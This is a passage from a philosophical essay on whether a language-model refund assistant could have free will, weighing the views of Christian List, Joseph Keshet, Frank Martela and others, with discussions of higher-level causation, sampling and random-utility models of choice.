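Stephen Yablo replies that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. Scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so "red" is the better description of the cause. The assistant's exact activations are too detailed in the same way, because if the customer had written "I got it on 3 May" instead of "I bought it on 3 May", thousands of activations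 would have been slightly different and the assistant would still have approved.

List and Peter Menzies put this in terms of the two counterfactuals. The exact activations fail the first one, because without them the assistant would probably have been in another "inside" state and approved anyway. On this account, the higher-level cause can even exclude the lower-level one. But this depends on whether the various "inside" states have similar effects. If the state produced by a typed date led to approval 95% of the time, and the one produced by a scanned receipt only 20% of the time, "inside the window" would be too coarse to be the difference-making cause. Researchers can check by copying the state from many kinds of request and comparing the effects.

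James Woodward, whose theory defines causes through interventions, questions the test that the exclusion argument seems to require. The test would change the higher-level state while holding every activation fixed, to see whether the state adds anything. This is impossible even in principle, because the activations determine which higher-level state the network is in. Since the test cannot be run, it cannot provide evidence that the higher-level state has no effect.

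Someone who thinks, as Kim did, that a cause must produce its effect can accept all of this and still insist that only the low-level process produces the effect. But that argument applies to the algorithm as well, because its multiplications depend on voltages in a chip, and many arrangements of voltages could implement the same multiplication. So Kim's argument gives no reason to count the matrix arithmetic as a cause but not the return-window state. The replies also don't depend on the more controversial theory of causal emergence, since they claim only that the coarser state is the right answer to a causal question.

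### More than one possible future

The second condition looks harder for a computer to meet. Apart from rounding effects, the input and the state of the random number generator determine the verdict, so it is unclear how the assistant could have done otherwise.

List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the assistant and its random number generator can be in three exact states before a verdict. Two lead to "approve" and one to "deny", so given the exact state, only one verdict is possible. A coarser description might treat all three as the same state, "has a request from inside the window and hasn't answered yet", from which either verdict is possible. The system is then deterministic at the exact level and indeterministic at the coarser one, and List thinks neither description is mistaken.

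Even the weather has this kind of openness, since "cloudy" can be followed by rain or sunshine without anything choosing between them. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, therefore requires forks that an agent can choose among, not just different outcomes of a random process. He imagines a random event in the brain that tips someone towards coffee instead of tea, and says the result might be luck. A forking token is similar, because the run could go either way but the random draw that settles it isn't a choice.

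A system also doesn't need to be unpredictable to make choices. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink, and his friends know it, but he could order something else. So a refund assistant that approves a request in 999 of 1,000 runs is no worse a candidate for choice than one that approves it in half of them. Raising the first assistant's sampling temperature would make its verdicts more varied but wouldn't bring it closer to free will.

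List asks whether the best explanation of a system describes it as considering options in light of its goals. He doubts that this is true of a chess computer, Dennett's example of a system that can be explained by beliefs and goals. We can also describe the computer as a rule that takes each position to the next, and List thinks this explains its behaviour equally well without mentioning choice. He would ascribe free will only where describing the system as an agent is clearly better. He thinks this could be the case for an AI system so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible.

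That standard is somewhat loose. Nobody can write out the chess rule for every position, and List concedes in a footnote that if we need the program's objective function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice from the description. What counts as "practically infeasible" also depends on our tools. List can say that the assistant wouldn't lose its free will if researchers learned to explain every refund verdict through circuits, because he treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, not as its definition. In the same way, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, not the ability itself. Dennett, by contrast, sometimes defined an intentional system as anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent.

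### Why sampling is not authorship

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), Joseph Keshet concludes that language models lack the free will that matters for moral responsibility. He argues that responsibility requires actions that express an agent's commitments, which the agent can answer for, justify or take back. We can blame someone for deliberately deceiving a friend, but normally not for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure.

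According to Keshet, such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. A system has intrinsic intentionality if its states are about something for the system itself. A person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" understands the thought and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Self-attributed action is the capacity to take one's actions as one's own. Keshet holds that transformer-based models have neither.

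He doesn't think sampling supplies what is missing. A model that answers the same prompt in different ways may seem to be choosing, but he replies that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He also doesn't think models choose when they generate several lines of reasoning and keep the most common answer, since a program can count the answers without treating any of them as a reason.

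This argument is convincing about the sampler but shows little about the network. Adding a random draw can't make a system capable of choice, but it also doesn't show that the rest of the system wasn't choosing. Keshet would reach the same conclusion about greedy decoding, which involves no sampling, so his case rests on the claims about meaning and ownership.

For the first of these, he draws on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could get their meaning. He thinks text still dominates models that also process images or sound. He also points to training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of human text and, he says, never samples its own output. That is true of the first stage of training, but developers commonly train reasoning models further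 by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This weakens his argument from training, though it doesn't prove that a model's states mean anything to it.

Keshet also answers two objections that List's readers might raise. The first is that we can usefully explain models by beliefs and desires. Keshet replies that this is a fact about how we predict them, and that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to it. The second comes from compatibilists, who hold that free will is compatible with determinism. Keshet accepts this, but says that even compatibilists require an agent to respond to reasons and regard its actions as its own, whereas statistical correlations govern what a model does.

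The contrast between correlations and reasons may be too sharp. If flipping the return-window state changes the verdict as the shop's policy requires, the assistant's behaviour depends on something that is a reason under that policy. This dependence is real even if the assistant learned it from correlations in text. Keshet also requires the system to recognise the reason as a reason, which the intervention doesn't test.

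The evidence on ownership is also mixed. Planting a concept in Claude Opus 4.1's activations changed whether it disowned an inserted word, so at least one model has internal states that affect whether it claims a word as its own. But the model hadn't produced the word, and Keshet could reply that claiming an action isn't the same as owning it.

### What the disagreement is about

List and Keshet agree that randomness doesn't amount to choice and that free will doesn't require indeterministic physics. Some of their disagreement is about what "free will" means. Keshet uses the term for the agency that makes someone responsible. List uses it for something that great apes probably have, and says that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. List could therefore accept Keshet's conclusion that today's models aren't morally responsible and still say that some of them choose.

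List and Keshet disagree about whether explanatory success is evidence of agency. Suppose we can predict the refund assistant's verdicts on thousands of varied requests by assuming that it has the goal of applying the policy and a belief about whether each purchase is within the time limit. Suppose also that changing the "belief" inside the network changes the verdicts as predicted, and that no simpler account does as well. List would take this as good evidence that the assistant has that belief. Keshet would still consider the state to be like the thermometer's reading, however well the account worked.

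List considers it largely an empirical matter whether AI systems have stable beliefs, so more experiments of this kind could change his mind about a particular model. Shifts in models' preferences between contexts would count against some models. It is harder to say what could change Keshet's mind, because he holds that the right functional organisation isn't enough. A test of what a state does therefore can't by itself establish that the state means something to the system. One would first need a theory of what makes a state meaningful to its owner, and philosophers don't agree on one even for people.

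### Martela's view and the objections to List

Frank Martela has taken List's framework further. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports his 2025 finding that generative AI meets all three conditions. Neuroscience News describes his two cases as Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious drone. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explains that we apply his test from the outside, and that something has free will if we have to assume it makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour.

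An imaginary drone can illustrate the conditions, but it can't show that any real machine meets them. Martela's test also treats explanatory need as sufficient for free will, whereas List treats it as evidence. List says he aimed to set out criteria, not to claim that current systems already meet them. He rejects Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will because it might suggest that the functional kind is a lesser version. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with.

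John Daniel Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, criticises List's theory of human free will, and the criticism also applies to machines. Wright accepts that a deterministic system can branch at a higher level and that theories of decision-making need to treat people as having options. But those theories are meant to explain behaviour, not to establish when blame is justified. Someone who worries that determinism undermines responsibility is asking for a kind of control that the theories may not cover. The refund assistant's options could be indispensable for predicting its verdicts without giving anyone grounds to blame it.

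Wright also argues that physical facts limit what we ordinarily say an agent can do, so we can't simply set them aside. This worry may be more pressing for software than for people. Nobody can record the exact state of a person's brain, but the shop could in principle store the assistant's weights, input and random numbers, then replay the run and get the same denial each time. If the shop then said that the assistant "could have approved", the customer might fairly ask in what sense. List would answer that approval was possible given the assistant's goals and its information about the case, but Wright's opponent of determinism wanted to know whether it was possible given all the facts, including the physical ones.

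*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue goals without moment-to-moment human control. It reserves strong free will for systems that can revise their ultimate goals in light of their values, which it says requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt. It says no current AI system has strong free will. The practical worry is that a company could avoid blame by saying that the system made the decision.

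That worry is reasonable, but List's theory would hardly help such a company, because he separates free will from responsibility. Even if the refund assistant chose in List's sense, the shop could still be responsible for putting it in charge of refunds. The critique also misreads List when it claims that he treats higher-level descriptions as convenient summaries without causal power, since his third condition requires higher-level states to be causes. The demand for revisable goals is a more serious challenge. An assistant might respond flexibly to every request but be unable to question the policy it applies, and List's conditions don't require that ability.

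### A theory of choice with noise in it

List's counterfactuals describe an agent that reliably acts on its intentions. People are less reliable. For example, someone offered the same two drinks on different days may choose differently. Psychologists and economists describe such behaviour with random-utility models, such as Thurstone's, which add a random part to each option's fixed value. If the random part is Gumbel noise, a person who values approving a refund at 2.0 and denying it at 1.0 would approve exactly as often as the assistant does at temperature 1.

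So a noisy system can still count as a chooser, at least in the sciences that List appeals to. But researchers interpret the random part differently. Thurstone treated it as real fluctuation in how a person perceives or evaluates the options. Economists such as Daniel McFadden mostly use it for influences that the researcher can't observe, in which case every choice might have a good reason. For example, a commuter who normally takes the bus may take a taxi because of a heavy suitcase, and this looks random only to someone who doesn't know about the suitcase.

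Neither interpretation fits a language model well. Software adds the sampler's noise after the network has computed the logits, so the noise is neither an unobserved reason nor a fluctuation in how the network evaluates the case. The logits also needn't reflect what the model values. A model completing "The capital of Texas is" gives "Austin" a high logit because that word usually comes next in text, not because the model desires Austin. Sharing a formula with a theory of human choice is therefore weak evidence that a model has preferences.

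The evidence would be better if one set of values kept predicting the choices when the options changed. With fixed logits and Gumbel noise, adding "escalate" with a logit of 1.0 would give approval 57.6%, denial 21.2% and escalation 21.2%. Approval would still be 2.72 times as likely as denial. If escalation instead took all its share from denials, independent Gumbel noise would be the wrong model, but another random-utility model could still fit. No random-utility model could fit if adding "escalate" made approval more likely, say 80% instead of 73%, because a new option that doesn't change the other options' totals can only take cases from them.

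The assistant could easily fail this test, since mentioning "escalate" in the prompt may change every logit. People fail it too, since adding a clearly inferior version of a product can make the better version more popular. A failure would show that fixed values plus noise don't explain how the assistant chooses, but it wouldn't show that the assistant makes no choices.

A probabilistic version of List's control condition would require only that the state make the action much more likely, and do so across similar circumstances. The return-window variable could meet this condition, with its figures of 73% and 12%. The sampler could also count as part of the chooser, since List ascribes free will to the whole AI system, not to the hardware or any one component. The theory would then describe an assistant that applies the policy imperfectly, including its error rate.

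Such a theory can explain why approval was likely, but List notes that explanations of actions are usually contrastive, meaning that they explain why someone did one thing rather than another. The assistant's goals and information can't explain why it approves one of two identical requests and denies the other. If a human clerk had done this, we could look for a cause we had missed, such as a distraction or a sudden doubt about the receipt, but in the assistant's case we would find only that the random number generator had produced different numbers.
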